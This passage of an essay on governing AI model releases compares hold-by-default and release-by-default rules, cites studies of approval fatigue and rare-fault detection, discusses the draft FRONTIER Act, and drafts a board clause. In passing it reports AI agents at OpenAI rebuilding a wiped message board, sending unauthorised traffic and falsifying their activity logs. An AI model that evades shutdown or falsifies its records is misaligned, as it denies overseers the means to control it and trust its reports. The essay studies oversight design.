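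Thiokol's managers then sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. This was the approval that the procedure required, but it came only after NASA officials had in effect made the engineers argue against a launch that was already going ahead. The Presidential Commission called the decision flawed and thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

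The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a more complicated account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). NASA and Thiokol had come to accept O-ring damage over several years, and the engineers' evidence that night was weak by both organisations' usual standards. The engineers had seen damage after a warm launch as well as after the coldest one. Schedule pressure was therefore only part of the explanation. But when evidence is weak, it matters a great deal who has to prove their case. In the meeting, the gaps in the engineers' data became a reason to fly, although they were a reason to wait under the formal rule.

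A company can reduce this risk by announcing a release date only after the board has decided. It can also ask the board the same question every time, such as whether the developer has shown that the model meets the release standard. A member who asks for more evidence is then applying the rule and doesn't have to prove that the model will cause harm.

### Approving an action or vetoing it in time

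Engineers have long compared two ways for people to supervise automation. Under "management by consent", the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Under "management by exception", it acts unless the person stops it in time. These correspond closely to hold by default and release by default.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had twelve people supervise up to four simulated drones each and sometimes gave them bad automated advice. People performed clearly better when the automation needed their approval to act than when it acted unless they vetoed it, or when they controlled the drones manually. But the effects on workload and awareness depended on how many drones each person had and how reliable the advice was.

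Requiring approval only helps if the person giving it can see what they are agreeing to. Olson and Sarter (2001) had airline pilots fly simulated descents in which some of the proposals awaiting their consent conflicted with their goals or with what they expected the automation to do. The pilots missed many of the conflicts, especially under time pressure.

The American Patriot missile system failed in both ways during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018). In March a battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew had to authorise the shot and did so within seconds, killing both airmen. Ten days later another battery was in automatic mode, and the only thing preventing it from firing was that its launchers were on standby. The commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without intending to fire, and the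 system fired at what proved to be an American fighter, killing the pilot.

If a release requires the board's approval, an absent overseer can't let a model out. Requiring approval gives much less protection against overseers who are present but accept whatever is in the developer's summary. Overseers with only a veto have a harder task, since they have to notice the problem and object before time runs out. Still, a release board has days or weeks to act, while a missile crew has seconds, so the military cases probably overstate the difficulty.

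### Routine approval of AI agents' requests

Coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer, provide far more data on routine approval. Many ask permission before a risky step and wait until the user agrees, which is a hold by default on a very small scale.

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users also avoided the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

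Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

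Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they had less to lose than someone working on their own project. Even so, it is hard to attribute the whole result to these limitations, and a rule that lets through 86% of dangerous requests rarely works as a hold.

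More encouragingly, users in the same data rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for whole tasks. Plans come up less often than permission requests and are easier to judge, and model releases are closer to plans in both respects. A board that signs off on four large decisions a year is less likely to approve by reflex than one that signs off on every minor update.

Uninformative approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. An approval form that lists a model's test scores but not what the model could do if released would have the same defect.

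Careful code review doesn't seem to prevent cursory approvals either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents gave such approvals more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

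Reviews of finished code are slower and more deliberate. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

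The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests they were checking less. Better code and less checking probably both contributed to the rise in approvals.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and that tools that learn from past approvals could treat it as a sign of trust. A release rule can have the same flaw if it gives a faster review to any developer whose last five models passed, because those approvals justify a faster review only if someone was actually reviewing the models.

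### Rare faults are easier to miss

If nearly every model is safe, overseers will seldom see a bad one, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this low-prevalence effect by asking volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers could take as long as they liked but still missed far more tools when few of the pictures contained one.

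Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether breast-cancer specialists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six of the specialists later read all 100 in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed far fewer of the same cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening, seven were found by all six.

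In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a phone game about airport security, in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. The last row of the table follows from the detection rates in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

| Searchers | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
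|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, simulated luggage (Wolfe and colleagues) | 7%, with a target in half the pictures | 30%, with a target in 1% |
| Specialists, mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | 12%, with cancer in half the cases | 30%, with cancer in about 1% |
| Players of an airport game (Mitroff and Biggs) | 8%, for items that appeared over 1% of the time | 73%, for items that appeared under 0.15% of the time |

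The mammogram comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because one set of readings took place in a clinic and the other in a laboratory. Researchers also disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Some of the extra misses come from searchers giving up sooner or becoming less willing to call something a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the effect in its experiment to mind wandering, although the experiment involved only 60 people looking for letters on a screen. Experience doesn't seem to prevent the problem. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts reading X-rays became more reluctant to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while less experienced doctors became more willing.

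A release board reads a few long files and discusses them rather than viewing thousands of pictures, so nobody should apply these percentages to its votes. The comparison fits the staff below the board better, since they may read thousands of records of a model's behaviour looking for a few that show deception or an attempt to escape its test environment. If they miss those records, the board gets a summary with no sign of a problem and may approve a dangerous model even after a careful discussion.

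When unsafe systems are rare, a board's error rate could rise by a larger factor than its members' error rates. On the five-member board where two objections hold a release, suppose each member misses 12% of unsafe systems. If the members err independently, the board releases 0.09% of unsafe systems. If each member instead misses 30%, the board releases 3.1%, more than 30 times as many.

### Testing reviewers with planted flaws

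The most direct way to test whether people review is to give them something they should reject. A company could submit a release file with a missing test, or an appendix that contradicts the summary, and see whether anyone objects. It could also test the staff who read behaviour records by mixing in a few records of known misconduct.

Airports already test screeners this way, adding false images of guns or explosives to scans of passengers' bags and telling the screener straight away that the image was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that planted cases may also improve detection of real ones. Students looking for a rare letter found it more often when the experimenters scattered extra examples through the task. But the benefit depended on how often the planted letters matched the real target, so a board tested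 only on missing biology results may get no better at noticing a cyber risk.

Planted cases can also make reviewers more suspicious without improving their ability to tell good cases from bad. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, added known targets to raise the share of images containing one from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. A board might still want more suspicious reviewers if it thinks wrong releases do far more harm than wrong holds.

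A bigger difficulty for boards is the small number of tests. If a board catches five planted flaws out of five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, because a board with that miss rate would catch five in a row about one time in twenty. It would have to catch 29 in a row to bring the upper limit below 10%. Few boards review enough models for this, so a perfect score on planted files can't certify that a board is good, although planted files can expose a very bad one. Tests of the staff who read behaviour records can be much larger.

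Planted flaws can also be too easy to find, and members may recognise them as fakes. A company that tests itself has a reason to make the flaws easy to find and recognise, so an outside evaluator should write them. The company must also make sure that approving a planted file can't release anything. Evans and colleagues kept their planted mammograms out of the hospital's official reports, and Anthropic changed only the text that its testers saw.

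### Time, changed decisions and drills

Review time is easy to measure but often misleading. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours while the reviewers wrote fewer comments. The code was probably waiting in a queue for most of that time. Similarly, a file that sits unopened for 29 days and is read for ten minutes on the thirtieth would be recorded as a 30-day review. Deadlines can also affect when a review ends, and the FDA's approvals bunched just before its target dates. Active reading time is a better measure, but it can be too high if a member leaves a document open during lunch.

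Setting a minimum review time probably wouldn't solve this. Becker and colleagues note that making people wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect. Very short reviews are still worth investigating, because nobody can read a 400-page safety file in six minutes, but a long review is only weak evidence that the reviewer read the file.

A company can also count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this number reveals more about control than any other, including the number of stops, because it shows that objections can alter a result before anyone has to use a veto. But a developer can inflate it by including a reckless feature in the proposal and removing it when the board objects. A low number is also hard to interpret. Legislatures rarely reject regulations partly because ministers adjust them in advance, and developers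 may likewise adjust their proposals before the board sees them. Publishing a few examples would help if they included enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the changes mattered.

Drills test whether a company can stop an AI system. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every company to show that it has used its power to stop a system or tested that power under independent observation, or to admit that it has done neither. A useful drill would come without warning, perhaps on a Sunday when the person with authority to stop the system is on a plane. The observer would record how long it took to reach someone who could act and whether the system stopped.

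The system also has to stay stopped. During the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, the company wiped its agents' message board and rebuilt a service they had been using, but the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. A drill that ended when the old board disappeared would have counted as a success.

Drills can't reproduce the pressure of a real decision. A company loses almost nothing by switching off a test system for an hour, but someone who stops a launch that investors expect could lose their job. A successful drill shows that the equipment and phone numbers work, but it provides little evidence that the chief executive would accept a real decision to stop. A high number of real stops doesn't show that a company is careful either, because weak checks earlier on could have produced the problems.

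### The decision register and the two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which a company records each consequential decision before acting on it. The company would note who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they objected to, who made the decision, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. It would later add what happened. An independent supervisor would read the full entry, and the public would get a summary without the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object more safely.

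The timing of an entry matters most. If staff write up objections after the launch, the register can make it look as though the board heard them in time to act. Automatic timestamps would help. The company can also define "decision" too narrowly. A record of only the final release vote would leave out earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to classify as minor. The company shouldn't let agents write their own entries, because the agents at OpenAI falsified their activity logs.

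A register could make decisions worse if members start choosing whatever is easiest to defend in writing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers judge the process rather than the outcome. This reduces that danger but also rewards people who are good at producing tidy files. Three of these researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in companies adopting it.

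They also want developers to publish two figures for each new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access needs to finish a review whose contents it decided beforehand. If development speeds up and review doesn't, overseers will probably face more new models while questions about the previous one are still unresolved.

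Comparing review time with building time can mislead. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build one model and 60 to build the next, and independent reviewers spend 40 days on each. Review time has risen from a third of building time to two-thirds, although the reviews haven't changed. If the second review took only 20 days, the ratio would still be a third, but the reviewers might have automated a slow test or skipped it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a long review can be inadequate and a short one excellent, and they treat the timings as warning signs.

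They therefore add a completion rule to the clocks. Before development starts, the company would publish what it must finish before the next major step, such as particular evaluations and the review of any serious incident. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A completion rule could have required someone to explain that traffic before the evaluations continued, if the engineers had classed it as serious. A company that wants to keep its schedule can class such incidents as minor, so the supervisor should regularly check a sample of those it decided not to review.

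## Writing the clause for a missed deadline

Even a board whose members read every file will sometimes miss a deadline. For those cases, a drafter can choose a full release or an indefinite hold, but can also give the overseers more time, pass the decision to someone else or allow part of the release.

### Between release and hold

The mildest option is a single 14-day extension, which the board gets if a member writes down before the deadline what remains to be read or tested. With the earlier loss figures, a 14-day delay loses 13.7 units on average, while releasing an unreviewed system loses 200. Under release by default, the extension is therefore worthwhile if the board has more than a 7% chance of using it to reach a correct decision.

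An extension helps a board that is overloaded or waiting for a test result. It doesn't fill an empty seat, and a member who is stalling will ask for an extension every time, so the rule should allow only one per submission. It should be granted only on request, because an automatic extension would reward members for saying nothing.

Automatic referral to a named senior person works better for a tie or a vacancy. It also helps when members keep quiet to avoid blame, because one identifiable person has to answer. But members who know this person always approves can get a model released without signing anything. The senior person may also have proposed the release, or may fail to answer. A referral therefore needs its own deadline and default.

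The rule can also allow a staged release when the deadline passes, starting with a limited preview like the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.6. Suppose the preview provides a share b of the benefits of full release and causes a share s of the expected harm. With the earlier figures, the preview is better than a 60-day hold if 200s < 58.8b. A preview that provides 40% of the benefits is therefore better only if it causes less than about 12% of the expected harm.

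A preview suits an overloaded board if the open questions are about how people will use the model. It is a bad choice if nobody has read the part of the file about whether the company can contain the model. The developer can game this default by calling a release to a million users a preview, so the rule should cap the number of users. It should also set an end date, because otherwise a developer that is content with the preview has no reason to come back to the board.

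A conditional release opens the hosted model to everyone, but permission ends if a condition fails, for example if the developer is late with a weekly incident report. This suits temporary absences, since the overseers can look at the model when they return. The permission should end automatically, because overseers who missed one deadline may miss the next. A developer can game the arrangement by proposing conditions that will never fail, or by signing up so many customers that nobody dares to enforce the conditions. Conditions don't work for published weights, because the developer can't take them back.

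Finally, a hold can expire unless the overseers renew it. This works well against deliberate stalling, because an overseer who wants to block a model has to keep giving reasons. It is dangerous when the overseers are overloaded or absent, because the model is then released without a decision. The developer may also just wait for the hold to expire, and a stubborn overseer may repeat the same reasons at each renewal.

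### The FRONTIER Act's expiring orders

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would use expiring holds in emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, that means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

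The Secretary could start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The order ends seven days after that decision if it hasn't already lapsed. A developer that asks on day 1 and gets a decision on day 31 is free of the order on day 38, unless the Secretary has issued a final order by then.

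A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

If the Secretary does nothing, the restriction ends and the model can return to use. Once a developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary can't issue a final order before deciding the matter, so an unanswered request ends the restriction on day 45. The Secretary must answer a request to lift an order early within 14 days, but the bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline, so the order continues until it expires.

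If the office misses the main deadline and finishes its finding on day 46, it also loses its power to restrict the model unless the facts change. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. No other federal official could step in on the same ground, because the bill makes these orders the only means of doing so.

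The bill is a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two House committees on 23 July, with no further action as of 9 September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September. After the Hugging Face intrusion, he also wanted to add language on containing models. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

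### For and against letting an order lapse

The case for expiry starts with the Fable 5 directive. In *Congress Should Do Something*, an article about an earlier draft of the bill, Bullock (2026) complains that the government improvised with powers not designed for AI and gave Anthropic no due process. Under the bill, an order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, says these protections look real.

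Expiry matters most in the first 45 days, because the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Without an end date, a Secretary could keep a model offline by never finishing the case. The ban on repeat orders also stops the Secretary from restarting the deadline again and again, as Frances Kelsey could at the FDA. The Secretary must report any lapse and its basis to Congress within seven days.

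The main argument against expiry is that the danger may remain. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon on day 45 can still do so on day 46. The office responsible might also be weak. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill provides no money and puts the system under an official the Secretary could dismiss at will. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar criticism. An office as slow as the EPA's chemical reviewers would let many orders lapse by accident.

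Official inaction favours the developer before an order as well as after it, because the Secretary doesn't have to issue one. The largest developers would have to hire independent verifiers, who must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. But the Secretary only has to consider the referral. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to judge, before release, whether a model should be blocked. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, sees it as a strength that the Commerce Department would step in only when the risk was imminent.

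A temporary order can also last for years if renewing it becomes routine. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* explains that the Energy Department can temporarily order almost any change to the electricity grid. In May 2025, the department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open for 90 days, shortly before it was due to close, and renewed the order in August and November. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) describes such orders as legally questionable and a significant departure from past practice.

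Letting an order expire seems reasonable for a hosted model, which the company can shut down again if new evidence appears. It is much harder to defend for model weights, because a developer could publish them on day 46 and publication is permanent. The bill allows orders that cover only some users or channels, so the Secretary could block publication of the weights and still allow hosted access, but that order would expire on the same schedule.

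Under a chemical plant security law reproduced by CustomsMobile, an emergency order ended automatically if the government hadn't finished reviewing it within 30 days of a challenge, unless the Secretary in charge determined in writing that the threat continued. An official can write this determination quickly, which prevents accidental lapses but invites boilerplate. For model weights, Congress could allow one short extension on the same terms and then require the full finding.

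### Letting the default vary with risk

Under the loss formula, a hold does less harm than an unreviewed release only if it lasts fewer than pH / ((1 − p)D) days. The figures in the table are illustrative, but they show how widely this break-even length can vary.

| Release | Chance it is unsafe (p) | Loss if unsafe (H) | Daily loss from holding a safe one (D) | Break-even hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
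| Minor update to a hosted model | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 days |
| More capable model behind an interface | 2% | 10,000 | 1 | 204 days |
| Published weights of that model | 2% | 100,000 | 1 | 5.6 years |

The company can therefore release a minor update if the board doesn't respond, provided it can reverse the update. It should keep the more capable model internal, or release it only as a preview. It should keep the weights private until the board approves their release, however long that takes.

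The developer then has a reason to call every update minor. The FRONTIER Act has to draw a similar line, because it would make developers publish a new risk report for each "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of weights, that makes a catastrophic-risk assessment necessary. The definition is partly circular, because someone must decide whether an assessment is necessary before doing one. It also may not cover extra training that makes a model more capable without changing how the company offers it. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write detailed criteria, and each large developer would describe its own process for applying them.

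A company's rule can divide the work in the same way. The release team proposes a class for the update, because it knows what has changed, and the overseers make the final decision. They should compare the update with the last version they fully reviewed. Otherwise a developer could avoid a full review by splitting one large upgrade into twenty small ones.

If the company and the overseer disagree about an update's class, the stricter class should apply until they settle the dispute. An overseer could abuse this rule by disputing every update, but the pattern would be visible in the record, and the company would lose weeks at most. If the less strict class applied instead, the company could start selling an unreviewed model before the dispute was settled.

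### A model clause

This draft is for a five-member board. Its thresholds come from the earlier calculations, and a company with different estimates of harm should change them.

1. Class. The release team proposes a class: minor update, hosted release or publication of weights. Any member may move a release to a stricter class. Moving it to a milder one takes four members.
2. Clock. The board has 30 days, or ten for a minor update, from the day its secretary certifies that the file is complete. If the secretary hasn't certified the file or listed what is missing within three working days, it counts as complete. The board may stop the clock once, with one list of questions, until the developer answers.
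3. Quorum. The board can act only if at least three seats vote. A named alternate may vote for an absent member.
4. Threshold. A minor update or limited preview needs three approvals, general hosted access four, and publication of weights five. Approval of a wider release also counts towards a narrower one. The board has refused a release once there are too many objections for it to reach its threshold.
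5. Veto. One written objection on safety grounds delays a release by four days. An objection from the member responsible for a subject, on that subject, refuses the release.
6. Tie. Nobody has a casting vote, and a tie approves nothing.
7. Extension. Before the deadline, any member may extend it once, by 14 days, by stating in writing what remains to be checked.
8. Silence. If the board has neither approved nor refused a minor update by the deadline, the update goes out. The company holds anything else and sends the file to the referee.
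9. Referral. The referee is a named person who had no part in the proposal, and has a named deputy. The referee has ten days and one vote, which counts like a member's. The company may then make the widest release that has reached its threshold. If none has, it holds the model until the board approves.
10. Record. Before the company acts, the secretary records every vote, objection and silence, with times and reasons.

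The second version has the opposite default for hosted models. It replaces the last two sentences of item 9 with "The company may then give general hosted access unless the board has refused it." Publishing weights still needs five approvals.

### The opening case under both versions

Suppose it is day 30. Two members have approved, one has objected and two have said nothing. The company wants general hosted access, the objector isn't the specialist on the point in question, and nobody has asked for an extension.

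Three votes make a quorum, but the board hasn't decided. The release has two of the four approvals it needs, and one more objection would mean refusal. Under either version, the file goes to the referee, who has until day 40. The objector's four-day delay ends before then.

With the earlier error rates, two approvals and one objection are about 2.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. That lowers the chance that the model is unsafe from 2% to 0.8%, and the referee's vote then changes it again.

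| Referee's vote by day 40 | Chance the model is unsafe | First version (hold by default) | Second version (release by default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 0.2% | Limited preview; wider access needs a fourth approval | General hosted access |
| Objects | 6% | Refusal | Refusal |
| None | 0.8% | Hold | General hosted access |

If the referee doesn't vote, releasing the model loses about 80 units on average, while holding it for another 60 days loses 59.5. The first version holds it, which is slightly better unless the hold lasts more than about 81 days. If the referee approves, an immediate release loses about 18 units, so the first version is too cautious unless a fourth approval arrives within a few weeks. It still holds the model in that case because it counts approvals against all five seats, to discourage strategic absences.

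These figures hold only if the two silences are unrelated to the model's safety. If the silent members had doubts they didn't want to put in writing, the model is riskier than the table shows and the case for the first version is stronger.

The class of release matters as much as the version of the clause. If the company had asked to publish the weights, the single objection would have led to refusal under both versions. If the company had called the model a minor update, the objector could have moved it to a stricter class.

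The second version has a worse flaw, which doesn't show up in the opening case. The two approvals have no effect on the result, because only a second objection could have stopped the release. If the objection had been the only vote, with four members and the referee silent, the second version would still have released a model with a 14% chance of being unsafe. A company that prefers release by default for hosted models should require at least two approvals before the default applies. The opening case would still end in release, but a new model could no longer be released if nobody on the board attended.
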